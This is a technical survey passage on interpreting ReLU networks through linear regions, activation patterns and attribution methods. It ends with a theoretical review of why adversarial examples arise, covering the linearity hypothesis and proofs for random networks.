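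RENTT, the method of Monke and colleagues, rewrites the network as a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one neuron is active, so each path corresponds to an activation pattern and ends at the affine function for the region with that pattern. A complete tree for N neurons would have 2^N endpoints, so RENTT builds only the branches that the available data follow. The tree gives the same outputs as the network on those data. A new input may need a missing branch, which RENTT can add only if the original network is still available.

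These decision trees lack the readability for which people often recommend trees, because each test can involve every feature at once. Monke and colleagues themselves call the trees too complex to understand. They use effects and contributions instead, which anyone can compute for a single input without building a tree. They also extrapolate that the tree for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. Preto and Finger (2025) similarly point out in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* that an explicit list of regions and their linear functions can be exponentially larger than the network.

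A tree is more useful for diagnosis because it records how many inputs follow each path, which can reveal patterns that were rare in the training data. Monke and colleagues also found that some of their networks were linear over all the data, which suggests that a simpler model would have been enough.

### Exact integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an explanation method that takes in more than one region. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature i is

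(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the distance covered. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Programs normally estimate the integral from gradients at evenly spaced points. In a ReLU network it can be computed exactly, because the gradient is constant on each piece of the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur find the pieces with ExactLine, compute one gradient per piece and weight it by the piece's length. This works for class scores but not directly for softmax probabilities, whose gradients change even within a region.

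In the four-region network, the line from (0, 0) to (0.89, 0.91) crosses two regions. Both neurons are inactive for the first five-ninths of the line, where the gradient is (0, 0). Only h₁ is active on the last four-ninths, where the gradient is (1, 1). The average gradient is therefore 4/9 for each feature, and both attributions are about 0.40. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs 1.30 and 0.5. An estimate from four points, at 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ of the way along the line, includes only one point where h₁ is active. Its average gradient is ¼, which makes both attributions 44% too small.

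Errors of this size also occur in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact attributions for every test image on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a black image as the baseline. The usual approximation had an average relative error of 25–45%, even with enough points for the attributions to add up to roughly the right total, as is standard advice. Checking the total can miss errors because those in different pixels can cancel. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was much more accurate with fewer points.

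### Nearby inputs with opposite explanations

The inputs (0.91, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.91) are almost the same, and the network puts both in the positive class, with outputs of 1.26 and 1.30. But the line x₁ = x₂ runs between them, and h₂ is active only for the first. The coefficient of x₁ is −1 for one input and +1 for the other, as the table shows. Each cell gives the value for x₁ and then for x₂.

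| Explanation | At (0.91, 0.89) | At (0.89, 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | −1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Contributions | −0.91, 2.67 | 0.89, 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −1.42, 2.18 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0.87, −0.11 | 0.89, −0.09 |

The columns disagree even though every number in the table is correct to two decimal places, so an exact explanation can still be unstable. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, is stable for this pair only with some baselines. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the two paths stay on opposite sides of the boundary, and the attributions for x₁ have opposite signs. With (0, 1) as the baseline, the paths lie almost entirely in the same region, and the attributions nearly agree.

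The output is continuous, so the affine functions on the two sides of a boundary agree everywhere on it, and their coefficients can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. Here the difference is (1, 1) − (−1, 3) = (2, −2), which is perpendicular to the line x₁ = x₂, so both explanations give the same effect, 2 per unit, for a change that raises x₁ and x₂ equally. How much the coefficients change depends on the weights into the neuron that switches and on how strongly that neuron affects the output. Crossing a boundary can therefore reverse an explanation or barely alter it, and one cannot tell which from the number of regions.

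Contributions can be especially misleading near a boundary. At (0.91, 0.89), x₁ contributes −0.91 to the output of 1.26. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output to 0.5, because (0, 0.89) is in a different region. The affine function from the original region would give 2.17 there. That function correctly predicts that lowering x₁ slightly raises the output, but only until x₁ reaches 0.89.

An approximate method can give more stable explanations. Suppose a program draws a small, symmetric cloud of points around (0.9, 0.9) and fits one linear model to the outputs by least squares. Its coefficients are 0 and 2, halfway between the exact coefficients on the two sides of the boundary. They are wrong on both sides, but they change little as the centre of the cloud moves from one input to the other, provided the cloud is much wider than the gap between the inputs. Which explanation is more useful depends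 on whether the user wants to know about tiny changes or typical behaviour nearby.

This weakens one argument for exact methods. Chu and colleagues motivate OpenBox partly with a finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that two images can look alike and receive the same prediction but have very different interpretations. Exact computation removes the random error of a method like LIME, but it keeps any sudden changes in the gradient itself. Training can make gradients more stable, but this changes the network rather than the way it is explained.

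"Stability" can also mean that a method gives the same answer every time it is run on the same input. Barua and colleagues tested this by running their exact method, Re3, 50 times with different random seeds on 15 test inputs per dataset. Its feature rankings never changed, while the average correlation between runs was 0.09–0.73 for LIME and 0.51–0.94 for SHAP. Re3 was bound to get a perfect score because it uses no random sampling. This repeatability matters to an auditor, but the test does not compare neighbouring inputs.

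### Regions that contain a single input

If many inputs share a region, the region's linear rule describes the whole group. Barua and colleagues checked how often this happens in small networks. The table compares networks that have one hidden layer of 8 neurons with networks that have three layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. Each cell gives the one-layer figure first, then the three-layer figure.

| Dataset | Patterns in the training data | Test patterns absent from training | Test inputs in the largest region |
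|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12 → 35 | 0 of 8 → 2 of 11 | 47% → 27% |
| Wheat seeds | 26 → 52 | 2 of 15 → 8 of 25 | 19% → 17% |
| Phone motion sensors | 66 → 1,226 | 2 of 58 → 86 of 722 | 13% → 4% |
| Diabetes survey | 14 → 1,456 | 0 of 14 → 77 of 1,035 | 67% → 5% |
| Spam emails | 195 → 1,981 | 6 of 139 → 235 of 507 | 11% → 4% |

Barua and colleagues attribute the increase to depth, but the deeper networks also have 28 neurons instead of 8, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Either way, the spam result is a problem for any catalogue of rules that relies on the training data, because almost half of the patterns in the test emails did not appear in that data.

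In fully connected networks trained on MNIST images, Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for each image, so few images share a region. They found fewer, between 3,227 and 6,623, when a convolutional network first reduced each image to 128 numbers. But the coefficients then apply to those learned features, and someone still has to explain what the features mean.

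A linear rule for a region with one known input is still exact, but there is no other data in the region to test it on. It describes how the network responds to small changes in that one image, and there is no evidence that it is part of a general strategy. The explanations for ten thousand images in ten thousand regions may still be related, because neighbouring regions can have very similar coefficients, as the argument about jumps shows. A researcher has to compare the coefficients to find out whether they are similar.

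The size of the region limits "what if" questions, such as how the score would change if a flower's petals were wider. Barua and colleagues tried to measure this limit for the Iris networks. For each input, they divided the size of each neuron's z by the length of that neuron's weight vector and took the smallest result. With three hidden layers, the median was 0.109 in standardised units, and only 6.7% of test inputs had a value above 0.5. For a first-layer neuron, this calculation gives the distance from the input to the neuron's boundary. For a deeper neuron, it gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs. The change needed in the input can be smaller or larger than that, so their "safe" ranges are not guarantees.

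### Merging regions to make them readable

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) argues that the exact partition is too fine to interpret, because many cells are tiny or contain a single input and their explanations are hard to compare. Its method gives up exactness to get fewer rules. It first trains a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate the original deep network. It then groups similar activation patterns of the wide network into regimes and fits a new linear model in each. A separate linear classifier explains why an input belongs to its regime. Predictions are weighted averages of the linear models' outputs, although one model usually has most of the weight.

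The loss of accuracy varies by dataset. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the deep network had a typical error of 89 rentals, REALM 142 and a single linear model 203. For Californian house prices, the errors were 0.515, 0.608 and 0.830. REALM needed 150 regimes for the house prices, and the classifier that explains regime membership did noticeably worse there than on the other datasets. With so many regimes, the main difficulty in reading the model is understanding the choice of regime rather than the coefficients.

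Cheng and colleagues analyse the trade-off in an idealised model where each regime has a linear score and an input belongs to the regime with the highest score. An input stays in its regime if the perturbation is smaller than the gap between the top two scores divided by the largest difference between the top regime's weight vector and any other regime's. With random noise, the gap required for their guarantee grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of regimes. More regimes also leave fewer training inputs for each linear model. The best number of regimes depends on the dataset. On the bicycle data, the error was lowest with 10 regimes and rose as they added more, while on the house prices and a forest dataset it kept falling up to 200.

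REALM's coefficients explain REALM's own predictions. Its linear models learn mainly from the correct answers in the training data, not from the original network's outputs, so they can miss a mistake the network makes. They are a reasonable replacement for the network when someone wants a readable model, but they are weaker evidence in an audit of the network.

### Why does the region have these coefficients?

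The coefficients give the output's sensitivity to each input within a region, but not how the network produces that sensitivity. At (0.91, 0.89), the coefficient of x₁ is −1, which is the sum of +1 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. V contains only the total. In a large network, a coefficient is the sum of the contributions from every path of active neurons between an input and the output. A coefficient of zero can mean that no active path exists or that strong positive and negative paths cancel. If they cancel, switching off one neuron could give that input a large coefficient.

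Tracing the paths recovers some of this detail. Barua and colleagues drew them for one iris flower in a network with two hidden layers. Petal width acted mainly through three first-layer neurons, which fed a single second-layer neuron that supported the correct species. Line thickness in their diagram shows the size of a signal but not its sign, so paths that cancel look the same as paths that reinforce each other.

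Even a complete diagram would not show why those neurons have those weights. When the input is a photograph, each inequality that bounds the region constrains a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, and a person may be unable to tell what the images that activate a neuron have in common.

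## Do activation patterns group inputs by meaning?

If nearly every image has its own region, no single region can represent a concept such as "dog" or "the digit 4", but a group of regions with similar linear maps or activation patterns might.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, grouped regions by their linear maps. They trained four networks on MNIST. For each of the ten outputs, they took the map's coefficients and constant at each training image, clustered them, and averaged each cluster. They then replaced the map at every test image with the nearest average and measured the accuracy.

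| Averages per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Inception-v3 did no better than guessing with one average per output, but reached 96.6% with ten. The maps in its many regions therefore largely fall into a few clusters of similar maps. This doesn't prove that the clusters correspond to meanings. The network has to process an image before the right average can be chosen, so the choice may already contain much of the answer. Sattelberg and colleagues also warn that MNIST is a simple, nearly linear dataset.

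### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed a theory of what groups of activation regions mean. They call these regions "polytopes" and mostly study them in the space of a hidden layer's outputs instead of the space of input images. The activation pattern then covers only the neurons from that layer onwards, but the geometry is the same.

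Many neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers often study directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and it may represent a single feature. But a network can represent more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so one feature partly activates others. A ReLU can remove this interference if the interference is too weak to make the neuron active. Black and colleagues argue that describing a network only in terms of directions leaves out this effect of the ReLUs.

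Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar linear maps. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one neuron, so their maps should be similar unless that neuron's weights are unusually large. On average, therefore, the more neurons differ in state between two patterns, the more their maps should differ. They derive three predictions from this and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT2-small, a language model.

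### Do groups of regions have single meanings?

According to the first prediction, a direction with several meanings overlaps several groups of regions that have one meaning each. Black and colleagues first clustered the hidden-layer outputs for many inputs. They looked at the examples in each cluster and found that most clusters had a single meaning. Some InceptionV1 clusters corresponded to particular kinds of animals, and some GPT2-small clusters corresponded to DNA sequences or emotional states.

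They then clustered GPT2-small's activation patterns, using the number of differing neurons as the distance, and again found recognisable groups. One group in the early layers contained "http" and "https". Later layers had groups for spans of time, decimal points and terms for patients in medical trials. Patterns therefore retain a good deal of information about meaning, even though they record only whether each neuron is on or off.

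This modestly supports the prediction. The researchers judged meanings by reading examples, and labelled one cluster "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)". Clustering the raw outputs also worked, so the experiment gives no reason to think that patterns group inputs better than ordinary closeness does. The researchers also didn't trace each meaning of a neuron with several meanings, such as the one for dog noses and metal poles, to a separate group of regions.

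Another test suggested that meaning depends more on direction than on region. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT2-small. If meaning depended strongly on the region, even these directions should have changed meaning from one region to another. But most of them had a single meaning, and the same was true in InceptionV1.

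### Are boundaries denser where the meaning changes?

The second prediction is that more region boundaries lie between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with similar meanings. Black and colleagues took pairs of images, counted the neurons whose states differed between the two, and divided that count by the distance between the images' hidden-layer outputs. Without the division, images from different classes would have more boundaries between them simply because they are further apart.

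In the trained InceptionV1, the density of region boundaries was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10^-46). Black and colleagues also mapped the density on a plane through three images' hidden-layer outputs, but there were too many boundaries to see the difference between classes.

The difference grew towards the output. Black and colleagues expected this, because early layers represent lines and curves, which two pictures of dogs may not share, while later layers represent fur and faces. But training also pushes the later layers to separate the classes, so a difference between classes there is weak evidence that activation patterns group inputs by meaning in general. The untrained network showed no such difference, but it is a poor control. In another experiment, its activations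 converged on the same output for different inputs, possibly because of a quirk in this version of InceptionV1.

### Do regions mark where a direction stops being valid?

Multiplying all of a hidden layer's outputs by the same positive number keeps their direction but can change the predicted class. For example, scaling up InceptionV1's activations for a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah. The third prediction is that such changes happen where the activations cross a dense band of region boundaries. The boundaries would then mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning.

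The results only partly supported this. When Black and colleagues scaled activations down, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway to zero. The peak appeared even for random directions, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, they crossed fewer boundaries, yet the class still often changed. They conclude that the boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit.

Scaling up an input preserves its direction but can change its class, even within a single region. In the four-region network, the point (0.2, 0.1) has f = −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplying the point by three gives (0.6, 0.3), which is in the same region but has f = −0.1 and the opposite class. The class changes because the weighted sum triples, from −0.2 to −0.6, while the constant stays at 0.5.

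### Boundaries that barely matter

Counting the neurons that differ treats every boundary as equally important. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested whether the number of regions along a path indicates how nonlinear the network is there. They measured nonlinearity by absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along the path and a straight line joining the output's two end values. The function t, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, has only two pieces but an absolute deviation of 0.5. A function with a hundred pieces whose slopes all lie between 0.99 and 1.01 has a deviation of at most 0.0025 over the same interval.

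They measured both quantities in two kinds of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18, along 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. Across the training settings, the average rank correlation between the number of regions on a path and the deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They also made the CIFAR-10 task harder by assigning random labels to some of the training images. With 20% noisy labels, the deviation rose on practically every path in both networks. The number of regions rose on 95% of the paths in ResNet18 but on practically none in VGG8.

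In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 models of different widths on data with 20% noisy labels. Wider models always had more regions. The deviation increased with width only until the model could just fit all the training labels. Beyond that point, it fell together with the test error, meaning that neighbouring regions became more alike.

These results agree with Black and colleagues' assumption that nearby regions usually have similar maps. They also weaken the case for using boundary density to find changes in meaning, since a path can cross many boundaries while the output stays almost linear. Crossing a single boundary can also reverse a coefficient, as happens at the line x₁ = x₂ near (0.9, 0.9). However, Gamba and colleagues used only paths made of small shifts of one image, so they did not test whether boundaries are denser between classes.

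### Patterns as warnings of errors and unfamiliar inputs

Grouping inputs by activation pattern could be useful even if nobody can name the groups. If an input's pattern is unlike any in the training data, the network's prediction may be less reliable. Gaines and Bi list earlier work that uses the geometry of regions to predict errors, and work that uses activation states to recognise inputs from classes absent during training (open-set detection).

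The simplest such detector, which flags any input whose activation pattern is new, would raise far too many false alarms. In Barua and colleagues' three-layer spam network, almost half of the patterns produced by ordinary test emails were new. On MNIST, the detector would flag almost every image.

A better detector would measure how far a pattern is from the nearest known ones. It would still need to give more weight to the neurons that affect the output most, because many differences between patterns have little effect on the output. It would also miss any error that doesn't change the pattern. The adversarial example (0.55, 0.25) has the same pattern as the original input (0.5, 0.3), so no detector that uses only patterns can tell them apart.

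### Do patterns settle before weights?

Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Regime Change Hypothesis* that activation patterns settle early in training, and that later training mostly adjusts the linear maps within the regions. If patterns reflect how a network groups its inputs, that grouping would also settle early.

They prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a sufficiently small change to the weights leaves an input's pattern unchanged. Each neuron's z is almost never exactly zero, and it changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough change doesn't flip its sign. But the proof doesn't give a usable bound on how small the change must be, so it cannot show that real training steps are small enough.

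The evidence for the hypothesis comes from 18 combinations of network and dataset. After every training batch, Pérez-Corral and colleagues recorded the average change in the weights and the share of neurons whose on/off state had changed on a fixed set of validation inputs. They rescaled both curves to a common range and averaged each over all of training. A lower average means most of the change came early or in short bursts.

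Across all 18 cases, the average for the weights was a mean of 3.85 times the average for the patterns, and the median ratio was about 2.7. GPT-2 had the highest ratio, 12. Three of the four fully connected networks had ratios between 1.05 and 1.23, while the fourth, trained on MNIST, had the opposite result, with a ratio of 0.71.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues summarise the result as patterns settling about three times earlier, but they caution that the ratios compare relative amounts of change, not settling times. Their training method probably also contributed to the largest ratios. They didn't reduce the learning rate during training, and without that reduction the optimiser they used for GPT-2 tends to keep taking steps of similar size. GPT-2's weight curve averaged 0.97 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, so its weights hardly settled.

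Even a low rate of switching can add up over thousands of batches, so the final patterns could differ considerably from the early ones. The experiment also did not test whether inputs with similar patterns had similar meanings.

### Regions or directions?

Directions have a practical advantage over clusters because an input can have several active directions at once. A photograph of a dog on grass can have large components along both a "dog" direction and a "grass" direction. Clustering puts each input into one group, so it may need a separate group for every combination of features. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have about a million combinations. Black and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say they have not yet been able to use patterns to break a network's representations into features that people can understand separately.

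They defend regions by arguing that directions alone do not determine what the network does. Each combination of features produces different interference and can push different neurons above zero, so it is hard to predict which neurons will be active without running the network, unless the interference is always negligible. They suggest combining the two approaches by looking for several features within each pattern rather than assigning the whole pattern to one cluster.

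The directions view and the polytope lens agree inside a single region, because the network is affine there. They differ on how far beyond that region a direction keeps its meaning. The 64 directions in GPT2-small kept their meaning across many regions, which supports the directions view. The scaling experiments found limits, but region boundaries did not reliably coincide with them. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of the polytope lens justify its extra complexity, and later evidence has not strengthened the case for it.

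### Reading patterns one neuron at a time

A third option is to interpret each neuron separately. If every neuron represented one concept, an activation pattern would show which concepts were present in an input, and the number of neurons that differed between two inputs would be the number of concepts on which they differed. Black and colleagues chose not to interpret single neurons because so many seemed to have several meanings, but research from 2026 suggests that this problem is smaller than it seemed.

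Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These neurons can output positive or negative numbers, and a pole is one of those two signs. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

Cammarata also reinterprets InceptionV1, the image model in Black and colleagues' experiments. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, without a larger model or new training data. Cammarata concludes that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of ordinary design problems rather than superposition. If so, part of the original motivation for the polytope lens came from a flaw in one model.

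Other work suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to extract features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

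A neuron with a single function can still be active for unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Comparing activation patterns would count this neuron as a similarity between the two prompts, though they have little in common except the name.

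Patterns also leave out how strongly each neuron is active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word). The test kept only the most strongly activated neurons and allowed the model's loss to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. Most neurons therefore had little effect on any given prediction, but an on/off pattern weights all neurons equally. The largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so even a list of only the important neurons is long for a large model.

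The findings about single neurons therefore support looking at which neurons activate most strongly, and how strongly, more than they support comparing whole patterns. This approach already has some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

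## Do adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear?

An attacker can use the coefficients that explain a prediction to work out which way to push each input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Researchers had at first suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause.

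### How small changes add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to change every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its coefficient. If the average size of a coefficient is m, the score moves by

ε × m × n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the average coefficient is 0.01 and each input changes by 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255, the score moves by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.92.

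Each input contributes only 0.0003 to this total. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With coefficients of equal size, the score would typically move by 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times less. A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail under a deliberate perturbation of the same size.

Whether a movement of 0.92 changes the prediction depends on the gap between the top two scores. The arithmetic shows that a linear function with many inputs can be vulnerable, but not that a trained network has coefficients this large.

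Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The same attack produced an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network trained on all ten digits. Maxout networks are also piecewise affine, because each maxout neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions. Adding random noise to the training images barely helped, with error rates under attack still at 86–90%.

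The linear explanation also accounts for why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, replaced the linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data resemble the same linear classifier.

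FGSM's success is weaker evidence than these results, because its single step can succeed even if the gradient changes a lot along the way, as long as the scores keep moving in roughly the right direction.

### What has to stay constant

If the original and perturbed inputs lie in the same region, the gradient at the original input predicts the change in score exactly. The linear explanation requires only that the slope stay roughly constant over the length of the perturbation, which can also happen when the path crosses hundreds of boundaries and the slope changes little at each. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's class scores along an FGSM direction and called the curves "conspicuously piecewise linear", so they were not assuming a single region.

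Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, state the weaker condition precisely. For a network with one output f, whose sign decides the class, and a perturbation u,

|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u| ≤ ‖u‖ × max over ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ of ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖.

The left side is the error of the linear prediction. The right side is the length of the perturbation times the largest change in the gradient within that distance.

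If f were exactly linear, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ against the gradient (or along it, if f(x) is negative) would bring the output to zero. If the gradient near x differs from ∇f(x) by at most 10% of ‖∇f(x)‖, a step 12% longer is certain to change the sign of f, however many region boundaries it crosses.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. The change in the output equals the average slope along the perturbation times the perturbation's length, so changes in the part of the gradient perpendicular to the perturbation don't affect it.

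### Counting regions on the way to an adversarial example

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM version that the network classified differently, and a second line to a version with random changes of the same size. They used ExactLine to find the exact number of linear pieces on each line, and divided that number by the line's length to get a density.

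The straight lines between images and their adversarial versions crossed many linear regions, whereas a line would have had only one piece if both images were in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the surroundings of an image as often containing thousands of pieces. For one photograph of a bird that the network classified as a cat after an FGSM attack, the line towards the adversarial image had 213 pieces per unit of length, compared with 129 in a random direction.

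The table shows the density in the FGSM direction divided by the density in the random direction. Each cell gives the median, followed by the range of the middle half of the results. DiffAI is a training method designed to make robustness provable, and PGD here means adversarial training with the PGD attack.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
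| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial directions clearly cross more regions, however the network was trained. The pattern is weaker on MNIST, where about a quarter of the lines in the normally trained network had no more pieces per unit of length in the adversarial direction, and the DiffAI network showed no typical difference.

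Crossing many boundaries would not matter if the gradient were almost the same on both sides of each. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient on every piece of the line with the gradient at the original image, giving longer pieces more weight. The average relative error was over 250%. They concluded that the gradient at the image poorly predicts how the function changes along the line, and rejected the linear explanation.

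The experiment does refute the claim that an image and its adversarial version normally share a region. It also makes it unlikely that the whole gradient stays nearly constant in these networks. But a large change in the gradient need not mean a large change in the slope along the path. Consider

f = x₁ + ReLU(0.1x₁ + 2.5x₂)

on the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Halfway along, the ReLU neuron becomes active and the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (1.1, 2.5). The difference is about 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, a relative error of 250%. Yet the slope along the line rises only from 1 to 1.1. The gradient at the start predicts that f will increase by 2, and it actually increases by 2.1.

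With thousands of inputs, the gradient can change in many more directions that barely affect the output along the path. A few images with very small original gradients can also make the average relative error high. The 250% figure is therefore compatible with anything from a nearly straight output to a very crooked one. Counting the regions on a path doesn't show how straight the output is either, since Gamba and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of regions and the output's departure from a straight line.

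The choice of images also limits the test, because all the FGSM lines ended at an image that the network classified differently. The original gradient was therefore at least good enough to find another class, but the experiment does not show how accurately it predicted the change in the scores.

### Why random networks are almost linear

Mathematicians have proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights, such as those that have not yet been trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, one hidden layer of k neurons and one output:

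f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1, and there are no biases. The input has length √d, as it would if its entries were typically around 1.

A numerical example shows why one gradient step is enough. Let d = 3,072 and k = 200,000, so the input has length 55.

1. The output is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is about 0.7.
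2. About half the neurons are active. Each adds a vector of length 1/√k to the gradient, in an essentially random direction, and these add up to a gradient of length about 0.7.
3. If the gradient stays constant, a step of length about 1 brings the output to zero. This is less than 2% of the input's length.
4. Such a step is nearly at right angles to the input, and turns it by about one degree. Without biases, the chance that a neuron switches is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 0.57%. The step therefore crosses about 1,150 region boundaries.
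5. Each switch adds or removes a gradient term of length 1/√k. The signs are random, so the total change is about √1,150/√200,000, or 0.076. That is only 11% of the gradient's length.

The output follows the linear prediction even more closely than the gradient does, because a neuron that has just switched still has a z close to zero, so the switch barely changes the output. The function therefore stays nearly linear across more than a thousand boundaries.

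This estimate applies to a direction chosen before the weights are known, but an attacker chooses the direction after seeing them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore need a bound for all directions at once. They place a very fine grid over the possible perturbations and show that a large change in the gradient is extremely unlikely at any grid point. They then have to account for the points in between.

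With a smooth activation function, nearby points would have similar gradients. A ReLU network's gradient can change abruptly, so Bubeck and colleagues show that fewer than 4d neurons can switch on or off between a grid point and its immediate surroundings. These neurons have little combined effect if k is much larger than d. The theorem requires that k be at least a constant times d × log²(d) and not grow exponentially with a power of d. Under these conditions, a single gradient step of roughly constant length changes the output's sign with high probability.

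Bubeck and colleagues call this intermediate distance the mesoscopic scale. It is much shorter than the input's length but long enough to cross many regions. At shorter distances, the gradient jumps when individual ReLUs switch, and at distances comparable to the input's length, the function may be complicated.

In their experiments, a gradient step changed the sign for every sampled input when a network had one hidden layer and both d and k were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result for one hidden layer to a wider class of activation functions.

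### How much linearity do the proofs need?

An earlier theorem by Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, requires much less linearity. It applies to random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The proof moves the input continuously in the direction of steepest descent, updating that direction along the way. With high probability, the output changes sign within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

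The proof tracks how many active neurons switch off. Within the required distance, only about log(d) of the clearly active neurons in each layer can switch off, so enough remain active to keep the gradient above a minimum length. If the gradient turns, the path turns with it, so the output keeps falling at or above a minimum rate until it crosses zero.

Bartlett and colleagues extend the single-step result to deeper networks. Using the on/off matrices Dₗ, they split the difference between two inputs' gradients into one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the change in a single Dₗ, with the rest of the network before and after it. For two hidden layers, where W₃ produces the output, the difference between x and y is

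W₃D₂(x)W₂ × [D₁(x) − D₁(y)]W₁ + W₃ × [D₂(x) − D₂(y)]W₂D₁(y)W₁.

A term is small if few neurons in its layer switch and the surrounding layers do not magnify the effect. The narrowest layer up to that point limits how many independent directions the layer's output can vary in, and so how many possibilities the proof has to cover.

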